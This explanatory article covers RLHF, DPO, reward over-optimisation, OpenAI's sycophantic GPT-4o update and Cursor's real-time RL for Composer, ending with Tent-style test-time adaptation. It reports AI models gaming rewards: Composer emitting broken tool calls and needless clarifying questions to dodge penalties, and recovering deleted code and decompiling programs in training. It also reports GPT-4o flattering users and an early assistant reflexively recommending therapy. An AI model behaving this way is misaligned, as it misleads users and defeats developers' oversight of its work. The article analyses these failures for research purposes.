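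In each round, the model answers 512 prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Another network, the value function, predicts the score from the prompt and the text so far. The difference between the actual and predicted scores is called the advantage. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer scores better than expected and less probable if it scores worse. It can therefore reinforce a mediocre answer to a hard prompt.

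PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch of answers. After the first step, the model differs slightly from the one that generated them, and large steps based on old answers can ruin it. PPO therefore clips the objective so that once a token's probability has moved 20% in the rewarded direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result was 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit.

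Clipping limits how far the model moves in one round, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the SFT model over the whole run.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising a given text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

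Ouyang and colleagues also ran automatic tests. All the models in the table have 175 billion weights, and the last column shows InstructGPT's scores. Lower toxicity scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA), % | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
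| Toxicity, asked to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, asked to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning about a paragraph (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag), % | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

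InstructGPT's gain in truthfulness over GPT-3 depends on the prompt. When the prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, InstructGPT's score fell to 31.5%, compared with 24.2% for GPT-3. Across prompts, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

The toxicity results show that InstructGPT follows instructions better than GPT-3, including harmful ones. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful and much more toxic when asked to be offensive. It also gave shoplifting tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store. This is consistent with its training, which prioritised helpfulness.

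The lower half of the table shows what the researchers call an alignment tax, a loss of other abilities as the price of better behaviour. To reduce it, they mixed pretraining into the reinforcement learning, by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

This recovered most of the loss on reading comprehension and translation but very little on DROP. With worked examples in the prompt, the reading score recovered completely. When the researchers instead strengthened the KL penalty on the smallest model, raising β to 100 times its usual value, the losses remained and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts don't use.

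### What RLHF added to SFT

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the SFT model about 73% of the time. RLHF also accounts for nearly all the improvement on TruthfulQA, where SFT alone gained two points. The comparison is slightly inexact, because the SFT model in the table was trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, whereas the RLHF runs started from one trained for two epochs, with some pretraining text mixed in.

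RLHF also had more human data, which could explain part of its lead. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) helps separate the two explanations with an experiment on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Fine-tuning an SFT model on only the winning summaries barely improved it, whereas methods that also used the losing summaries did much better. So at least for summaries, much of the benefit comes from learning which of two answers is worse, information that the SFT loss leaves out.

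The kind of prompt matters too. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN data, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to that model 78% of the time. FLAN consists mostly of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Human preferences are useful for training a model on open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where there is no single correct text to copy, because most people can say which of two stories they like better.

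LIMA was competitive with an RLHF-trained OpenAI model after SFT alone, which is a reason not to overrate RLHF. But the two started from different pretrained models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much RLHF would have added to LIMA.

### Direct preference optimisation

PPO needs up to four networks: the model in training, the frozen SFT model, the reward model and the value function. It also generates new answers throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same objective with only the first two networks and a fixed set of comparisons.

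They start from the formula for the optimal policy and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is impractical to calculate, because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between their rewards, so it cancels out. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives

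$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here ρ(y) is the ratio of an answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under the SFT model.

In the earlier example, the probability of the better reply rose from 0.1 to 0.45, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 1.5. The probability of the other reply fell from 0.9 to 0.55, for a logarithm of about −0.5. The difference is 2, and multiplying by β = 0.5 gives 1, the original difference in reward. This difference can therefore be calculated from the two policies, and it gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that people prefer the better reply.

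In practice, DPO is much like SFT with a second, negative example. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion weights. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) estimates that DPO reaches about 80% or more of the final performance with far fewer resources, and says that it was the dominant method for open models in 2024. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) stresses its simplicity and stability.

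PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, but they learn from different data. PPO trains on answers the model has just written, while standard DPO trains on a stored set. That set is off-policy once the model changes, so DPO gets no feedback on new mistakes. A developer can collect fresh comparisons and run DPO again, but this makes the procedure less simple.

### Objections to human preference data

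Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that forty contractors can't represent everyone who uses a language model. They add that the researchers who wrote the labelling instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts also shaped the result. Those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This shows that the model had not merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. But the new labellers came from the same two companies, so the test provides little evidence of what other groups would prefer, such as older people or people who speak no English.

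A second objection is that raters reward answers that seem good but may not be. The copied summaries are a clear case, and InstructGPT has a milder version of the problem. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there is no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had instructed labellers to reward humility.

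By supervising their labellers closely, Stiennon and colleagues got them to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. This only helps if the researchers can tell which answer is better. If an answer contains an error that neither they nor the labellers can spot, training the labellers more won't fix the reward. Developers can instead use verifiable rewards when a program can check the answer, but that excludes questions such as whether advice is wise.

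The third objection concerns disagreement among labellers. A predicted preference of 60% for answer A over answer B could mean that every labeller is slightly unsure, or that 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. The reward model can't distinguish these cases, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one labeller.

In both cases, A's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the SFT model gave both answers equally often, the optimal policy with β = 1 would give A 60% of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds in favour of A would be more than 600 million to one. Real training stops well short of that but moves in the same direction, so the 40% who prefer B would get it less and less often. Ouyang and colleagues suggest models that developers can adjust to the preferences of particular groups, and say that no system can satisfy everyone at once.

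### AI feedback and written principles

One response to all three objections is to have an AI model make the comparisons, guided by written principles. Anthropic researchers introduced a well-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. As Rafailov and colleagues describe this approach, people supply a written rubric and a language model makes the individual judgments. The rubric is easier to inspect and argue about than thousands of private choices by contractors.

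*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) separates the principles by prompting a model to judge two replies on one stated principle, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". Separate judgments would let a developer openly set the balance between principles such as honesty and politeness, instead of leaving it to each labeller as a single ranking does.

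AI judges also have biases. In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Asking it which summary was more concise, as well as which was better, brought its choices closer to theirs. This supports using written criteria, although the researchers noticed the bias only because they had human judgments to compare with. Someone also still has to choose the principles, so with AI feedback the question of whose values are represented applies to whoever writes the rubric instead of the labellers.

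### Human preferences in current training

By March 2026, according to Lambert, much of the feedback used in RLHF came from AI. Developers were using more computation at every stage of post-training, but their emphasis had shifted first to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and then to training agents that use tools over many steps.

Lambert puts the amount of preference data at about 100,000 comparisons for InstructGPT and about a million for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that he helped to build. The role of this data in training has also changed. He says human preferences are still used, but they are developing more slowly and get less of the industry's attention. His example of a task for RLHF is now the style of a chat assistant, while his example for verifiable rewards is mathematical reasoning.

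## Repeating RLHF on live users: Llama 2, GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer

As RLHF changes a language model, its answers become less like the ones people compared to train the reward model, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. For example, if longer answers in the comparison data are usually better, the reward model can learn that longer is always better. This does little harm until RLHF produces answers much longer than any in that data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, having seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

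Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. The usual remedy is to collect comparisons of the current model's answers, train a new reward model on them and repeat. Developers first did this with paid raters before release. Some now also train on ordinary users' reactions to a model already in use.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring the effect with people would take a very large number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on these labels, and optimised a 1.2-billion-weight language model against each one. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could compare the score that training was raising with the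 gold score.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

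Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. According to the second formula, the gold score peaks at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

so even a small improvement in β lets training go much further. If α is 1, for instance, lowering β from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the peak from a distance of about 10 to about 20, and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0.

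Using a larger language model or adding a KL penalty helped less. A model with 6 billion weights gained less from the training than the one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty made training settle at a shorter distance but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. The result makes sense, because a penalty doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

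For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as the answers move away from the training data, as in the example about length. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If the score were the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, choosing higher-scoring answers would select partly for noise, but each extra point of score would still add half a point of quality on average.

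DPO has no separate reward model, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

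$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. A developer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 22%.

That is a discouraging return on a hundred times as much labelling, but the theory behind the formula assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance and that one answer's quality reveals nothing about another's. Training in rounds meets neither condition. Each round compares answers from a model that has already improved, and a good answer can help find similar ones.

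### Fresh comparisons in every round

Gao and colleagues also estimated what repetition could achieve. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With α at 1, β at 0.3 and a total distance of 20, it gives these gold scores:

| Rounds | Distance per round | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|
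| 1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 10.3 |

A single round of this length goes well past the peak and does worse than stopping halfway, while each of the four rounds stops before the peak. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption. The calculation also can't hold for a very large number of tiny rounds, because the predicted score would grow without limit.

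Anthropic had already tried the approach with people. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) first looked for over-optimisation by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained language models against one reward model and compared its scores with the other's. The scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the independent one.

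Their remedy was to train the best model they could, have crowdworkers compare its answers, add these comparisons to the existing data, and train a new reward model and a new language model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes these rounds as typically weekly. RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, so Bai and colleagues gave the crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

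To check that the benefit didn't just come from having more data, they trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of answers from early models, while the other used an equal mix of those, comparisons of best-of-n answers and comparisons from the new rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is good evidence that it matters which answers people compare, though the best-of-n data may account for part of the gain.

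New rounds of feedback don't help if raters are asked for the wrong kind of judgment. Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had been picking the more harmful of two replies to expose weaknesses, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few skilful replies to sensitive requests. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead.

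Meta used weekly batches on a larger scale for Llama 2, its 2023 family of open models. Raters wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it hasn't seen answers from the latest language model, so Meta gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning.

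Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5. Up to V4 it used only rejection sampling, which generates several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model on it as in SFT. After that it added PPO. V3 learned only from answers that V2 had written, and it got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all the earlier ones. Its researchers say this solved the problem, but they give no figures.

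Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2 above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, but the final version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters put the two about level, with 36% wins for Llama 2, 31.5% ties and the rest losses. The human raters saw different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the reward models used in training gave Llama 2 its most favourable results, which is what over-optimisation would produce. Meta checked for over-optimisation directly with another reward model, trained on public data, and found no sign that the scores were diverging.

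Both companies restarted from an earlier model in each round, so they kept the data from previous rounds but not the weight changes. Both also relied on paid raters with written instructions. A company with millions of users can get feedback from them much more cheaply, but it can't instruct them on how to give it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name. The update it finished releasing on 25 April made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

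OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second and longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. After SFT, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of the user. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

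OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This can happen even if the signal itself doesn't change. In the following example, which uses invented scores, only the weights of the two rewards change.

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total, weighted 80:20 | Total, weighted 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
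| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Training favours the honest reply at 80:20 but flattery at 50:50, even though the main reward still ranks the two replies correctly. OpenAI didn't publish the real weights or publicly test each change separately, so it is unknown how much the thumbs data contributed. The company said the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this was general.

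Before release, the model generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, where a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although research on related problems was under way. OpenAI released the model because of the evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' impressions.

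The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release procedure. It said that it would

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
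- add sycophancy to the evaluations it runs before release;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

These steps should make a similar fault easier to catch. In its earlier account, OpenAI also promised to change the training itself, including by giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That addresses the cause more directly, but long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than a click on a button.

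The GPT-4o case differs from the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. In their experiment, the gold labels were correct by definition, and the reward model learned them imperfectly. They mention, but did not test, the problem of raters preferring answers that only seem good, which also affected InstructGPT. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Fresh comparisons correct a reward model that wrongly predicts what people will choose, but they help little when people reliably choose the flattering answer, since the new data will favour it too.

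### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. It first trained on live users with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

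$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new checkpoint and collect data from it within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Multiplying the two gives almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

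In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code for the user. Cursor does most of its training in simulated programming environments, but as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The new system, which they call real-time RL, does not need to simulate either.

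Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and the training program updates all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new checkpoints in a day.

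The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and raise the risk of over-optimisation. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, and the model needs large batches to improve.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
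| Time taken to respond | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Some of the measures are also better evidence of code quality than others. An edit that stays in the code has usually held up in real use, though it might also stay because nobody looked at it closely. Whether a user sends a dissatisfied message depends more on their mood, and a more agreeable model could reduce the number of such messages without writing better code.

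### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer found two flaws in its rewards while it was training on real users. Both let it avoid a penalty without doing the work.

One problem involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these calls never led to a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, which a broken call avoids.

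A discarded example produces no gradient, so training did not directly reinforce the broken calls. It probably encouraged them indirectly. Each failure made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely, and since the probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1, the share of broken calls could grow because training never penalised them. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

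The other flaw led Composer to ask unnecessary clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Cursor still wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage unnecessary questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the share stabilised.

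Tab's reward also has a safe option, since showing no suggestion earns 0, and this is useful because a programmer loses little when none appears. But a Composer user has asked for a piece of work, so the reward has to count a response that avoids the work as a failure.

### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since every step from data collection to the reward calculation may contain a flaw. But they argue that hacks are more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that hacks the reward gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack works like a bug report. They say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want.

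The argument depends mostly on the condition in that last step. In both of Cursor's hacks, the rewards failed to reflect what users wanted, and training made the behaviour more common even though the users were real. Cursor's staff had to find the problem and change the reward. Monitoring can also find such problems in a simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model in simulated training that recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file and, in another case, decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both with monitoring tools, without involving users.

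GPT-4o is a harder case for the argument, because the users in the A/B test liked the faulty model. A person who asks for working code usually finds out fairly soon whether it works, but someone who asks whether to quit their job may give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up and learn only much later, if at all, that it was bad advice.

Users did help to expose the fault, as Cursor's argument would predict. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports complaints that the model had become overly obsequious, and OpenAI acted within days of the full release. But OpenAI's staff had to interpret these complaints, while the thumbs data and the A/B tests had favoured the model. Live users therefore make a hack harder to sustain when it leaves their task visibly unfinished, but much less so when it pleases them.

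Code can have faults of the second kind too. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security hole can easily go unnoticed for longer. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as its models take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should help with faults that a user can see in the result.

With a shorter cycle, a company can also release more versions before anyone notices a problem. OpenAI began rolling back its GPT-4o update, a single new version, about four days after the release began. In that time, Cursor could release 19 versions at one checkpoint every five hours, each trained on reactions to the one before. A later section covers how to test models that change this often.

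### How often deployed models change

Loops like Cursor's were still unusual in late 2026, at least among systems that companies have described publicly. In its post about Tab, Cursor said that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months. Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* likewise describes frontier models' weights as frozen after release.

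Releases since then mostly follow the same pattern. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), from August, describes additional training on selected data, then SFT, then reinforcement learning, all before release. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that a later Grok model was going through a similar sequence in November.

Cursor has emphasised other methods more. Its announcement of Composer 2.5 describes using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and giving the model written hints at the point where it made a mistake, but doesn't mention real-time RL. For Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* reports using trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how developers work with AI agents. So users' behaviour still shapes new models, but here it did so through the training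 data for a named release. Cursor hasn't said that it stopped the live loop, and other companies could be running similar ones without announcing them.

Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than 20 startups built on AI systems that improve with use. Many of these systems only save memories or revise their own instructions. Before a company routinely updates a model's weights, it needs good ways to protect privacy, limit forgetting, handle deliberately corrupted feedback and restore an earlier version. Gradient Flow expects routine weight updates to catch on first in fields with a lot of valuable work and clear feedback. Programming fits that description well, but personal advice, which people increasingly wanted from ChatGPT, does not.

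## Test-time adaptation without labels: Tent and image classifiers

An image classifier trained on clean photographs can fail badly in fog, noise or blur. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested a small network that recognised 68.9% of ordinary photographs, but only 15.3% in heavy simulated fog and 1.3% under heavy noise. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose software learned from clear weather. In fog, the car has to recognise what is ahead before anyone can label foggy images and fine-tune the model on them.

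Researchers usually study the problem with artificial corruptions. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C contains copies of its 50,000 validation photographs, each altered by one of 15 kinds of corruption at one of five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for smaller images in 10 and 100 classes. The model adapts without access to the labels in these datasets.

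### Learning from a rotated image

Sun and colleagues gave their network a second task that needs no human labels. A program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and records the angle, which the network then has to predict. For a language model, predicting the next token of its prompt can serve the same purpose.

The network has shared lower layers that split into two branches, one for naming the object and one for predicting the angle. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses. During use, the program then does the following for each image:

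1. It makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image and rotates them.
2. It takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, which change the shared layers.
3. It classifies the image with the changed layers and the original naming branch.
4. It discards the changes.

An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes for the next image. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The second column is for a network that learned both tasks in training but stayed fixed during use.

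| Images | Ordinary network | Both tasks, fixed | Adapted to each image | Adapted online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| Glass blur | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Fog | 15.3 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 13.4 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 33.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from keeping the model's updates as new images arrive, because thousands of images with the same fog provide much more information about it than a single image does. The online results therefore depend on a stream in which the corruption stays the same or changes gradually.

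It isn't obvious that practice at guessing angles should help a network name objects. With l_m as the naming loss and l_s as the rotation loss, a small gradient step on the rotation loss changes the naming loss by about

$$\Delta l_m \approx -\eta\,\nabla l_m\cdot\nabla l_s$$

so it helps when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. This varies with the subject. On video frames, adapting to each image raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, compared with the fixed network that had learned both tasks. Accuracy on aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues suggest that rotation is a less meaningful task for aeroplanes.

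The method works only if the developer included the rotation task in the original training, so someone who has just the finished classifier can't use it without retraining.

### Tent: adapting by becoming more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, removed this requirement by using the classifier's own uncertainty as the loss. They measured it with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

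where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Suppose a model gives a foggy picture a probability of 0.6 for "car", 0.3 for "van" and 0.1 for "bus". The entropy is

$$-(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.1\log 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

With three classes, entropy is 1.10 when all are equally likely, falls to about 0.61 when the probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and is 0 when the model is certain. Wang and colleagues chose entropy as the loss because confident predictions are more often correct and because heavier corruption makes a model less certain.

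Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a standard range. For each feature x, such a layer calculates

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The mean μ and standard deviation σ normally come from the training images. Tent calculates them from the current batch of test images instead, so if fog has shifted a feature or narrowed its range, the layer corrects for this. After the model makes its predictions for the batch, Tent takes a gradient step to reduce their average entropy, adjusting only the scale γ and the shift β, which make up less than 1% of the weights. The new values apply from the next batch on.

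The table gives percentage error rates at the highest severity. In these tests, Tent adapted to the test images before making its final predictions.

| Images | Unadapted | New mean and deviation only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |

Replacing the old means and deviations accounts for more than 80% of the improvement in both rows, and lowering the entropy adds the rest. Tent's error rate on ImageNet-C while adapting online, averaged over all severities, was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for the new means and deviations alone. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reports error rates at the highest severity of 82.0% for an unadapted network of the same type and 68.5% with the new means and deviations.

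Tent doesn't help with every kind of shift. It brought no improvement on two test sets that other researchers had made by repeating the original collection procedures. The pictures in these sets differ from the originals in subtler ways than added fog. When a model trained on photographs of house numbers had to read handwritten digits, Tent reduced its error from 18.2% to 8.2%. In the opposite direction, which is harder, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

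### Why confidence is a risky target

The entropy loss contains no information about which class is correct. If z_j is the raw score for class j, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -p_j\,(\log p_j + H)$$

A gradient step raises the scores of classes with a probability above e^{−H} and lowers the others. In the foggy picture the threshold is about 0.41, so the score for "car" rises and the other two fall, even if the vehicle is a bus. The gradient pulls the model towards its existing prediction, rather than towards a label as in SFT.

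A useless model can also minimise the loss. A model that answers "car" with certainty for every picture has an entropy of zero, but on ImageNet, with 1,000 equally common classes, it would be right 0.1% of the time. With a single image, the easiest way to lower the loss is to give all the probability to the leading class. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate the loss over a batch, which makes this solution harder to reach but still possible.

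Over a long stream, wrong predictions change the weights in ways that lead to more wrong predictions. Maharana and colleagues call this error accumulation and treat it as a separate problem from catastrophic forgetting.

Press and colleagues built a benchmark called CCC to test this over longer runs. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. One corruption fades in as another fades out, balanced so that the images stay about equally hard for an unadapted model. The researchers count a method as collapsed when it does worse than the unadapted model. On the easiest version, the unadapted model's accuracy was 34.1% and Tent's was 3.9%.

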